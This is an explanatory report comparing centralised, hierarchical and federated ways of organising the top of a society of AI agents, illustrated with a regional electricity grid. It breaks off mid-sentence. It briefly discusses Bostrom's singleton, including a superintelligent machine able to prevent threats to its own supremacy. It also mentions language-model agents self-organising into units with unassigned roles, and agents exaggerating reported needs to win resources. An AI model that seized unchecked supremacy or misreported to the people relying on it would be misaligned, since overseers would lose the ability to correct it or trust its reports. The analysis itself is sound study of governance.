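# How the top of a society of AI agents could be organised: centralised, hierarchical and federated designs compared

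## What an apex agent is, and three ways to organise one

An apex agent is the body at the top of a society of agents, and its decisions bind the whole society when the members disagree. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by acting, such as a person, a company, or a computer program that can run equipment and send messages. A society of agents is a large group of agents that affect one another by working together, trading, competing or exchanging messages. The apex may be one agent or several that decide jointly, as a council does.

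Computer scientists have been designing small societies of this kind since about 1980. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes them as open and long-lived, meaning that members with different goals and abilities come and go while the society and its rules persist. Nobody has yet put an apex over a large society of independent AI agents. The closest existing example is the orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results, but it usually commands a team that one owner set up and can switch off. Evidence on how to organise an apex therefore comes from theory, from human and animal organisations and from these present-day teams, and it only partly applies. For instance, governments rule people, who can't be copied or reset as AI agents can.

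### Bostrom's singleton

The most general account of a single top comes from philosophy. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, because no agency would stand above both.

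Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. He also counts cases with no governing body, such as a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another and so gives everyone else a reason to adopt it. Such a code would not be an apex, because an apex has to be a body that takes decisions. But an apex need not rule the world, and its members may be able to remove it.

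Bostrom sometimes favours a singleton because it could solve coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly in its own interest but all end up worse off. In an arms race, every state would gain if all spent less on weapons, but none dares to cut spending alone. An agency above the states could set a limit and enforce it. He also has in mind problems such as a race to colonise space that uses up common resources, a state or clique that uses a decisive technology against everyone else, and evolutionary pressure that drives a population towards a future nobody in it would choose.

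Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. Human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and if the trend continues, it ends with one agency at the top. A group with a large enough lead in artificial intelligence could stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow as coordination problems worsen, particularly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. The historical argument is the weakest of these, because empires have also broken up into dozens of states. Bostrom also notes that some technologies could make a singleton less likely, since cryptography may make strong central control harder.

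The main danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When one state among many ruins its economy, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton has no rivals or neighbours to correct it in these ways. Bostrom's partial remedy is for a good singleton to deliberately maintain different societies within itself. Either one mind or a council at the top could do this, and his arguments mostly concern whether the world should have a top at all.

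An apex may also decide very little. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that the inhabitants hardly notice, because it enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and leaves them to pursue their own aims. An apex does not have to be the strongest or cleverest member either. A town council binds companies far richer than itself, and a referee gives orders to players who are stronger than he is. Both depend on other people being willing to carry out their decisions. Rank and strength are likewise separate in hierarchical agency, the relation between a group that acts as an agent and the agents inside it.

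### A region's electricity, organised three ways

Suppose 1,000 agents run a region's electricity supply, each controlling one installation, such as a wind farm, a battery, a substation or the heating of a large building. Most of the time they can look after their own equipment. But on a cold, still evening when demand exceeds supply, somebody's power has to go off. Every agent has reason to hold back its own reserve, and if they all do, the whole region may lose power. An apex agent can decide what each agent gives up.

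In the centralised design, one apex agent reads the reports of all 1,000 workers and sends each of them orders. *Quality Indicators for Collective Systems Resilience* (De Florio, 2014) describes the general form as a single focal entity that tracks everything that happens and works out the response alone.

The hierarchical design puts layers between the top agent and the workers. One top agent directs 10 managers, each manager directs 10 supervisors, and each supervisor directs 10 workers, which makes 100 supervisors and the same 1,000 workers. Agents send reports up and commands down. In the strict form that Horling and Lesser describe, agents talk only to those directly above and below them, so no agent in the example deals with more than 11 others. The managers get their authority from the top agent, and the supervisors get theirs from the top agent through the managers.

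The federated design keeps this tree, but each of the 10 managers now heads a bloc, a self-governing group with its own supervisors and 100 workers. The 10 heads form a council that replaces the top agent. Decisions need 7 of the 10 votes, so any 4 blocs can stop a proposal. The blocs have handed certain subjects to the council, such as the order in which districts lose power in a shortage, and decide the rest themselves.

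| Design | Who settles a dispute | Whom the apex deals with | Where the 10 managers' authority comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One agent | All 1,000 workers | There are no managers |
| Hierarchical | One agent | 10 managers | The top agent, which can withdraw it |
| Federated | A council, by 7 votes of 10 | 10 bloc heads, who are also its members | Their own blocs |

The hierarchy and the federation have the same workers, the same layers below the top and the same message routes. They differ only in where authority comes from. In the federation, a council replaces the single top agent because the blocs own the authority that the council uses.

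### Lent authority and owned authority

This difference is easy to miss, because a hierarchy can also leave many decisions to its managers. Horling and Lesser describe multi-divisional hierarchies, in which each division has complete control over its own product while a higher body evaluates the division and offers guidance. Such a hierarchy might look identical to a federation until the top tries to take back authority.

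Political scientists distinguish between decentralised and noncentralised human governments. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Noncentralization* (2006) explains the second term, which Daniel Elazar, a scholar of federalism, coined in the 1960s. Centralisation and decentralisation are two ends of one scale, along which a centre can move power up or down. A noncentralised system has several centres of power, and none of them can legitimately make such a move alone. The United States is the standard example. Its national and state governments both draw their authority directly from the people, not from each other. A constitutional amendment must be proposed by two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or by a convention held at the request of two-thirds of the states, and then approved by three-quarters of the states.

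The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction. A central legislature in a unitary state can typically revoke local authority at will, while a federation's constitution typically prevents either side from changing the division of power alone. *Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva, 2023) distinguishes a federation by the fact that at least two bodies each have the final say on at least one subject, whereas in France or Israel one central body has the final say on everything. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *What is federalism* compares a unitary state to a pyramid of higher and lower ranks, and a federation to a honeycomb whose cells differ in scope but not in status.

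Suppose the manager of a coastal district refuses to release its battery reserve. In the hierarchy, the top agent can overrule or replace the manager. In the federation, the council can settle the matter with seven votes if the blocs have given it authority over reserves. Otherwise, it can only negotiate.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the common government in a human federation acts on citizens directly, alongside the member governments. The electricity council in the example reaches the workers only through the bloc heads, so it depends more on their cooperation than a national government with its own courts and tax offices depends on its member governments.

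Engineers also use the word federation more loosely than political scientists do. In Horling and Lesser's survey, it means a group of agents that has given up some autonomy to a single delegate, with no council or vote required. The delegate is often a broker that matches requests to members that can meet them.

### Mixed designs, and no apex at all

Few real systems use only one design. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, observes that many blend central and local control. His examples include power grids, where regional controllers make local adjustments under the guidance of a central dispatch centre. Horling and Lesser describe a sensor network that combines two structures. Neighbouring sensors form groups, each group sends its readings to one leader, and a hierarchy above the leaders merges the readings into an overall picture. In experiments, this arrangement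 could handle thousands of sensors and targets.

A society can also use separate structures for separate jobs. The electricity agents could report through a hierarchy and still vote on their rules as a federation. A useful comparison covers one job at a time, because a design that suits reporting may not suit enforcement.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, expects the best architecture for a large system to lie somewhere between one central agent and complete decentralisation, probably with some hierarchy. He offers this as an engineering judgement, without measurements. He also thinks the choice between top-down and shared authority depends on the task, because top-down authority is efficient for command but vulnerable to failures near the top, while shared authority is more resilient but can be slow and prone to disputes.

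The baseline for all three designs is a society with no apex. De Florio calls this flat arrangement heterarchical. Its agents have no superiors or subordinates and compete for resources in a market. He rates it as much more tolerant of failures than central or hierarchical control, but no agent has an overall picture, and the performance of the whole is hard to predict.

Rules can replace some of the orders a commander would give in such a society. Horling and Lesser describe a study by Shoham and Tennenholtz of robots crossing a grid to reach their destinations. A central planner would have had too many encounters to reason about, and robots that negotiated every encounter would have had to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead designed traffic laws in advance that prevent collisions and still let each robot arrive within a bounded time, so nobody had to give orders once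 the robots were moving. An apex is worth adding only for tasks where it does better than such rules.

### Six points of comparison

Horling and Lesser report general agreement that no single form of organisation suits every situation, so one overall score for each design would hide most of what matters. This report instead compares the designs on six points: responsiveness, robustness and control in a society that is already running, and the feasibility, political plausibility and transition risk of how it might come to exist.

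- Responsiveness is how quickly and how fittingly the collective reacts to an event. If a storm brings down a power line, an order that arrives within a second and cuts off a hospital is fast but unfitting.

- Robustness is how much of its function the collective keeps when parts fail, err or fall under an attacker's control. De Florio argues that resilience, a closely related property, has no absolute value, because every system copes with some conditions and not with others. A dog can flee a danger that announces itself by ultrasound, while a human, for all his other advantages, hears nothing. Any claim that a design is robust should therefore name the failure. A society that shrugs off the loss of 50 workers may collapse when an intruder takes over its top agent.

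- Control runs in both directions. Downward control is how far the members do what the apex decided. Accountability is how far others can inspect, correct or replace the apex. The two can come apart: a world dictatorship and a world republic might command equal obedience, but only in the republic could the citizens vote the government out.

- Feasibility is whether known or foreseeable means would suffice to build and run the design.

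- Political plausibility is whether those with the power to create or block a design would accept it. For the electricity region they would include the owners of the power stations, the regulator and the government. Their answer can change with events, as it did for states after each world war.

- Transition risk is the chance of serious harm while one arrangement gives way to another. Bostrom warns that an attempt to create a singleton by force could be costly where opponents have significant power, and adds that an attempt to prevent one can be costly as well. The electricity region would face a smaller version on the night when control passes from a single agent to a council, if for some minutes both send orders to the same substations.

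## When a group of agents counts as a single agent

A group is a collective agent if people can usefully explain its behaviour by goals and beliefs of its own. Newspapers explain countries this way when they write that one wants a treaty and another fears it, and such sentences often predict what the countries will do next. The 1,000 electricity agents would be a collective agent if outsiders could predict their behaviour by treating them as a single agent that tries to keep the region supplied. If each one only guards its own installation, they are not a collective agent, even if their organisation chart has an apex.

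### A test by prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can work from the laws of physics (the physical stance), work from what the system is for (the design stance), or credit the system with beliefs and goals and ask what a rational agent would do if it had them (the intentional stance). Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague on systems made up of humans and AIs, applies the intentional stance to groups. He told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that he calls a system an agent if this stance gives a short and efficient description of it. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the cat would be enormous.

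Kulveit's post is a conversation with Claude, an AI model, which suggested three test cases that he accepted. An ant colony counts as a single agent because it is easier to predict by treating it as something that tries to survive, grow and protect its queen than by tracing every ant. A random crowd does not count, because individual behaviour and the physics of crowds explain it better. A company, which has strategies and beliefs about the market, usually counts.

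Successful prediction is a measurable test of agency, but some philosophers require more. Christian List's definition, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) applies to collectives, requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) also notes that philosophical accounts of group agency generally require much more than coordination.

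The definition needs one change, because even a stone counts as an agent if it is assigned a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Such a description is never wrong and predicts nothing. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) therefore separate trivial agents from those whose behaviour changes with their circumstances, and they use a simulation to measure how well a group passes as a single agent.

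The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, *q*. A citizen's utility, a number for how much they value an outcome, is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *Q* is the total pollution of all five countries and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, but lose from the total. The researchers then changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. For comparison, they made a baseline prediction that pollution levels would not change.

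The results depended on the countries' decision rule. Under median voting, the single-agent model's error was 88.6% smaller than the baseline's. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, it was 95.0% smaller. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline, probably in part because no model can predict whom the draw will pick. A country with one permanent dictator would fit the model perfectly, because the country's utility function would be the dictator's. The researchers chose simplicity over realism, so the percentages are weak evidence about real countries, but they show that the same citizens can form a collective agent under one decision rule and not under another.

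A group may also have a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor picks whatever action the critic rates highly, and the critic only tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, yet the pair behaves as one agent that does. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes work by Riedl in which language-model agents organised themselves into goal-directed units with roles that nobody had assigned.

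### Kulveit's hierarchical agency

Kulveit uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents made up of other agents. The term isn't specific to the hierarchical design, since it applies to a federation as much as to an army. He thinks the mathematics for it is missing. Game theory describes how two companies or two states cooperate with and threaten each other, but no equally good theory describes how a company and its own staff do so.

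Kulveit wants three things from such a theory. It should represent the group and its members as the same type of object, so that groups can be members of larger groups. It should be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels. And its objects should have something like goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees.

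His hardest case is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, and their goals match the cult's almost perfectly, so comparing goals alone reveals no problem. Yet they have lost some of their agency to the group. In a family that works well, both the family and its members can do more than they could apart. A good theory would distinguish between these groups, and anyone designing an apex would want to know which kind they were building.

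Each existing theory covers part of how a group of agents can form a single agent. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and combining preferences, describes how members determine a group decision, but the result is usually something like a contract rather than another agent. In a market, the whole and the traders influence each other, but Kulveit told Filan that trading alone describes too few kinds of interaction. Even a few side deals outside the market would change how it behaves. The pollution model is closer to what he wants, because citizens and countries are both agents with utility functions. But its countries have no preferences about their own citizens, so it could not describe a group such as a cult, which does have preferences about its members.

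One reader of the post objected that everything might still depend on the goals of the agents at the top. Kulveit replied with the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has only a little agency as a group. If a federal council had similarly little agency, its good intentions would have little effect.

The same reader doubted that one formal theory would help, because economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects and combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit answered that some instructions have to be exact. For example, a developer can tell an AI system to become less surprised by what it reads, either in plain words or with a formula for the gap between two probability distributions. The plain words work under light training, but under heavy training the system's notion of surprise is likely to drift, with pathological results. He expects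 the same problem with any plain-language rule for how an agent's values may evolve.

Another objection was that a human mind is not really a set of agents, and that viewing it as one appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. This matters little for a society of AI agents, whose members are already agents. One commenter raised the more serious objection that physicists often need different laws for large systems than for their parts. If groups and their members also follow different laws, no theory can treat them alike, and Kulveit's first wish cannot be met.

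### Three judges and a broken contract

A council at the top needs consistent beliefs before it can act as one agent, and voting can fail to produce them even when every member reasons perfectly. List and Pettit (2002) illustrate this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a court of three judges, an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

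| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges is consistent, but the majority finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. This inconsistency, called the discursive dilemma, arises because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only the one judge who supports both finds him liable. An electricity council could likewise find that a shortage is coming and that only power cuts can prevent a collapse during a shortage, but still vote against any cuts.

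List and Pettit prove that the trouble does not lie with majority voting as such. They consider any rule that turns the judgments of two or more members into judgments of the group, on at least two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The group's judgments should be complete (it accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No rule can guarantee all this and also meet three conditions:

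- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments.

- Systematicity: the group's view of a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

The court example shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the group must treat propositions with equally many supporters alike. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not both" have two supporters each. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies "valid contract", a proposition it did not accept. The proof extends to larger odd numbers by adding members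 in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. With an even number, a tie on "both" is enough to produce a conflict between the conditions.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved an impossibility theorem about combining people's rankings of three or more options. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit explain that Arrow's theorem does not directly cover decisions on several connected propositions. Their own impossibility theorem about such decisions was the first of many, according to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018).

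### Ways out of the dilemma

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. The court could give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and applying the law to derive the verdict. The defendant would then be liable. But members may disagree about which propositions are the premises, and the group can reach an outcome that nobody wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise wins by two votes to one, and together the premises require the sacrifice.

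Giving up anonymity means one member's judgments become the group's. A milder version lets that member decide only when the votes conflict, and gives the others a right of appeal. List and Pettit think many companies work roughly this way, with directors who keep the company's commitments consistent and shareholders who can revolt.

The members might also talk until their views converge, so that the rule no longer has to work for every combination of views. They don't have to agree completely, only enough that they can be lined up from left to right with all the supporters of any proposition on one side of all its opponents. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent.

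A fourth way is to require a large majority and accept that the group will have no view on some questions. A group judging *k* propositions stays consistent if it accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members. The electricity council's threshold of 7 votes out of 10 is enough for three connected propositions, because at most 3 of the 10 blocs oppose each accepted proposition, so if all three are accepted, at least one bloc supports them all. Four propositions would need a threshold of 8 votes.

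Finally, a group can go back on an earlier decision. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If a majority opposes the cuts, the party can overrule that majority or reopen one of the earlier votes. Whoever decides which vote to reopen then has much of the power.

### Adding up goals

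Even a council with consistent beliefs still has to decide what to want. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group has only one way to combine its members' goals. Each member must choose between gambles so as to maximise its expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities. The group must do the same, using the same probabilities. And if every member is indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

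*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

A constant may be added without changing any decision. If the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and none opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so someone has to choose them, and that choice is political. Utilities have no natural unit, so a member could multiply all of its utilities by ten and still make the same choices, but its influence on the sum would grow tenfold. Suppose two blocs share 100 megawatt-hours, and the utility of each is the square root of what it gets. Equal weights give them 50 each, while weights of two to one give 80 to the first bloc and 20 to the second.

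If each bloc instead values every megawatt-hour equally, the one with the larger weight gets everything, and with equal weights every split is as good as any other. The combined agent then has no reason to insist on tossing a coin for the whole supply, even if the blocs thought that fairest, because an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Members also have a reason to exaggerate their needs, since the group can often learn their utilities only by asking.

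Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, concludes that the weighted sum is often the wrong model. He thinks of an agent as a coalition whose parts keep their own interests and bargain with one another. On this view, members that cannot foresee every future decision should agree on a decision procedure, preferably one that rewards honesty. A simple example of a decision procedure is to have one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece, so that neither has to reveal how much they like cake.

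In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo first applied the idea to the goals inside a single mind. He treats them as subagents that look after themselves, and supposes that they bargain with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. Outside pressure affects each subagent's bargaining position but does not dominate it. An unintelligent subagent can keep its influence after others become far cleverer, because it secured that influence earlier. He thinks companies and countries can work the same way. His example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has weighed their rights against the benefits of central power ever since.

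One objection to coalitions is that they waste opportunities. If several agents with the same beliefs fail to maximise any weighted sum of their utilities, there is usually another plan that all of them would have preferred. Ngo answers that members often cannot build the ideal merged agent without giving one of them power that the others would not trust it to use fairly. They may sensibly accept some waste to keep a veto. This is a good reason for blocs to federate, but a weaker one for agents that can inspect each other's programs and verify a merger.

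Ngo is less sure what would hold a coalition together. With no outside enforcer, later and cleverer versions of an agent will be tempted to break promises that earlier versions made in ignorance. He hopes that an agent which wants its successors to keep its promises will see reason to keep those of its predecessors, but he calls the whole account speculative. He also worries that an organisation in which every member has a say in every decision will gradually stop functioning, and suggests clear boundaries between the members' responsibilities.

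### Where each design gets its goal

In the centralised design, the apex sets the region's goal by fiat. Voting can't make this goal inconsistent, because the workers don't vote on it. But the wishes of the 1,000 workers count only as much as the apex cares about them. In Harsanyi's sum, a selfish apex would give itself a weight of one and everyone else zero. If the workers don't act on the goal, it remains the apex's alone and the region is not a collective agent.

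In the hierarchical design, the top agent decides that hospitals come first, and each manager works out what this requires in its district. Some of the original purpose can get lost at each step as the goal passes down the chain. Suppose the top agent orders the coastal manager to cut 50 megawatts, and the manager finds it cheapest to switch off a pumping station that supplies a hospital in the next district. The manager has met its target, even though the top agent wanted to put hospitals first.

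In the federated design, the region's goal is whatever the blocs have agreed on. The blocs keep more of their own aims than workers under a single top agent do, but the region has no goal on subjects they haven't settled, so an outsider can only predict each bloc separately on those subjects. Bargains struck at different times may also conflict, as the party's promises did. The pollution experiment is somewhat encouraging, since countries that took the median vote were almost as predictable as single agents. But those countries voted on one number, while a council rationing electricity would vote on many connected questions, which can give rise to the discursive dilemma.

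## How fast information reaches the top and decisions return

Suppose a wind farm on the coast stops producing at six in the evening. Its agent reports the loss, and another agent adds it to the reports from the other 999 installations. The apex then works out how much power the region lacks and sends orders back to the agents that must use less. The society can act as one agent only as quickly as this loop runs, and most of the delay is time the agents spend reading.

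### Radner's model

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity and measured the delay between receiving information and carrying out the firm's decision. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, sets out the rules. A processor can read one item and add it to a running total in one step. Sending the total to another processor takes no time, but the receiver needs a step to read it.

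In an example from *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001), two managers total ten reports. Each adds up five, which takes five steps, and then one manager adds the other's result in a sixth step.

In general, *P* processors divide *N* reports equally and work through them side by side. They then merge their results in pairs, so each further step halves the number of results. The least possible delay is

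⌊*N*/*P*⌋ + ⌈log₂(*P* + *N* mod *P*)⌉

The first pair of brackets means rounding down and the second means rounding up. *N* mod *P* is the number of reports left over after dividing them equally among the processors, which merge these leftovers along with their own results. For the region's 1,000 reports, 100 processors take 10 steps to add up 10 reports each, then 7 steps to merge the 100 results into one.

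| Processors | Steps to total 1,000 reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 17 |
| 200 | 13 |
| 500 | 11 |

When processors add 1,000 numbers together, the first 99 extra processors save 983 steps, and the next 400 save only 6. More processors shorten the adding but leave more results to merge, and each merging step can at most halve the number of results. Cukrowski puts the useful limit at *N*/2 processors for *N* items, because each processor needs at least two items to add. Even if all the processors shared one memory and could read each other's results with no delay, adding 1,000 numbers would take 10 steps.

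The benefit of sharing the reading among several agents depends on how long each report takes to read. If an AI agent needs a second per report, an apex that reads 1,000 reports alone takes almost 17 minutes, while 100 readers take 17 seconds. If it needs a millisecond, the apex alone finishes in one second and hardly needs help.

The model covers only questions that agents can answer piece by piece and in any order, such as "How much more power do we need?" or "Which battery has the most to spare?" It does not cover tasks such as drawing up a repair plan.

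### The 10-10-10 tree

The electricity hierarchy is slower than it could be. Its supervisors need 10 steps to total their workers' reports, its managers need 10 more to total the supervisors' results, and its top agent needs another 10, for a total of 30. By Radner's formula, the same number of processors (111, counting the supervisors, managers and top agent) could finish in 16 steps. The tree wastes time because the managers are idle for the first 10 steps and the top agent for the first 20.

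In Radner's fastest tree, everyone, including the top agent, starts on the workers' reports at the same time, and agents of several ranks report directly to the top. Cukrowski quotes Radner as saying that the telephone company AT&T called this skip-level reporting, but that the practice did not seem to be widespread.

Adding helpers can slow down an apex that reads everything they produce. Suppose 25 helpers divide 1,000 reports equally and work at the same time, each reading one report per step. They finish after 40 steps, and the apex reads their 25 summaries in 25 more, for a total of 65. With 100 helpers, the reports take only 10 steps, but the apex then needs 100 steps to read the summaries, for a total of 110. An orchestrator that checks every piece of work in a team of coding agents can create the same kind of queue.

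A faster hierarchy can also be more accurate. In *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, Schulte and Grüner (2003) modelled managers who look for the best of many projects by comparing two at a time, with a fixed probability of error in each comparison. The fastest hierarchy was more likely to find the best project than either of two balanced hierarchies, because a project had to win fewer comparisons to reach the top. But the managers in this model all want the same thing. Cukrowski finds that if errors matter and managers disagree about what they are looking for, the best structure varies from one problem to the next. The fastest hierarchy may therefore not be the most accurate for a federation of blocs with their own aims.

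In the federated design, a bloc head knows its own bloc's total after 20 steps. It needs 9 more to read the other heads' totals, so all ten council members know the region's position after 29 steps. Voting then takes more time.

### From the total to an order

Decisions take fewer steps to travel down than information takes to travel up, because each agent has only one order to read. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) describes a simple rule that gives each division its ideal amount plus its share of any surplus, or minus its share of any shortage. Suppose ten districts of equal size need 1,000 megawatts in total and the region has 900. The top agent tells each manager to give up 10 megawatts, each manager tells its 10 supervisors to give up 1 each, and each supervisor tells its 10 workers to give up 0.1 each. The top agent doesn't need to know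 what any particular worker does, and the last order arrives after step 33.

This rule is best only if a given shortfall does equal harm at every installation. If one is a hospital and another a swimming pool, the reports have to include how much harm a shortfall would do at each, as well as how much each needs.

Conditions change while agents add and merge data, so they base every decision on data that is somewhat old. In Van Zandt's model, where processors share one memory and communication takes no time or processing, a central office that divides a resource among 1,024 shops uses data 14 steps old. If the centre instead divides the resource among 16 divisions, and each of these divides its share among 64 shops, the divisions use data only 10 steps old. But the centre then uses data 18 steps old, because it has to wait for the divisions' totals. The extra layer raises the number of calculations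 only slightly, from 3,073 to 3,137.

However, *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* finds no general rule that decentralising reduces delay, because a manager who is reading a subordinate's report can't read current data at the same time.

When conditions change fast, it can be better to read less. Meagher and colleagues studied an organisation that estimates one changing quantity from *n* imperfect reports. Suppose the quantity is the strength of the wind over the region, each report has an error with variance 1, and the wind's strength drifts by a random amount with variance *v* in each step. If the organisation takes new reports at every step and processors cost nothing, the expected squared error is

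1/*n* + *v*⌈log₂*n*⌉

The first term shrinks with more reports because their errors average out. The second grows because the wind keeps changing while the agents combine the reports. With *v* = 0.01, the best number of reports is 64. With *v* = 0.1, it is 8. During a storm, an apex that waits for all 1,000 reports may know the wind less well than one that asks eight agents. Asking so few works only because every agent is measuring the same thing. To find a single fallen power line, the apex needs the report from that line.

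### What summaries lose

A total is easy to pass on because it leaves out almost everything. Words also lose detail, since each one covers a range of cases. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a model in which a salesman tells an engineer what kind of problem a customer has. The broader the word he uses, the longer the engineer needs to find the exact problem. The best code has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems. Suppose the code has only two words, and problems lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with their frequency rising in a straight line from zero at 0. The word for the common end should then cover 39% of the scale and the word for the rare end 61%.

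A region's code saves time on an ordinary day, but the top agent matters most when something unusual happens. If the code has 20 words for degrees of demand and only one, "fault", for everything else, the top agent can't tell a blown fuse from the start of an attack. It then has to send a question back down through every layer.

A society must also decide whether all its members should use the same code. Garicano and Prat explain that a common code helps units work together but describes each unit's problems less precisely. A hierarchy can impose one code on all its districts. Blocs in a federation are more likely to keep codes that suit them and translate at the council, where some detail will get lost.

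### Hayek's argument and the bandwidth reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather the knowledge it needed. In a passage that Garicano and Prat quote, he wrote that this knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and often contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals. Much of it concerns a particular place and moment, such as which machine is idle this afternoon. People can also use skills and hunches they couldn't put in a report. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, with market prices conveying what that person needs to know about the rest of the economy.

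AI agents may escape some of these limits. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AI agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth and may be copies of one model. One coordinating agent could then in principle deal with every member directly, without many layers of management. But they also argue that dispersed knowledge is a reason to have many agents. A single top-quality model is too expensive for most tasks, so they expect cheaper specialists to serve particular needs.

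High bandwidth most weakens the claim that a centre couldn't take in all the information. No human planner could read a thousand detailed logs every minute, but a large enough AI system might. Copying also weakens the claim that a centre can't obtain knowledge that nobody can put into words. If the coastal battery's agent has learnt to recognise trouble but can't explain how, the apex could run a copy of that agent and consult it. But the copy won't know what happens after it is made, and a bloc in a federation may refuse to provide one.

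Hayek's point about time holds up better. In Van Zandt's model, agents share a memory and have no communication overhead, yet local decisions still use fresher data because combining data takes time, however quickly the data travels. But the divisions in his model are parts of a calculation, and a single apex could run a separate part for each district. The time needed to combine data is a good reason to settle local questions with local data, but not necessarily to give local agents their own authority.

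### When agents have reason to misreport

High bandwidth doesn't correct false reports, and a simple allocation rule may reward them. Under Van Zandt's rule, each of ten equal districts gets the amount its manager reports needing, minus a tenth of the total shortage. If the coastal manager overstates its need by 10 megawatts, the apparent shortage grows by 10, but the coast's share of it grows by only 1. The coast therefore gains 9 megawatts, and the other nine districts lose 1 each. If all ten managers exaggerate by the same amount, nobody gains, and the top agent overestimates the region's shortage by 100 megawatts.

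A centre can also fail because it doesn't adjust to what is happening. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared studied China's famine of 1959 to 1961 and found that rural death rates were higher where food production per person was higher. They attribute this to the state's system for taking grain, which based the amounts on expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when harvests fell short. Productive regions could therefore lose more grain than they could spare. Officials who exaggerated their harvests made the shortfalls even harder for the centre to notice.

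AI agents could report a bad harvest within seconds, and they need not fear punishment as those officials did. But an apex that sets quotas from last month's figures can make the same mistake, however fast messages reach it. Tomašev and colleagues say that copies reduce misalignment within a collective, so misreporting should be rarer if all the agents are copies with the same goal. It should be more common in a federation, because blocs keep their own aims.

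### Layers in smart matter

Layers can also carry information down, so that local agents act with some idea of what is happening elsewhere. Hogg and Huberman (1998), in *Controlling Smart Matter*, tested this in simulations of a material full of tiny sensors and motors. They modelled a chain of elements joined by springs, with its ends fixed and a force pushing every other element out of line, much as a heavy load buckles a beam. An agent at each element could push back. The researchers compared four arrangements:

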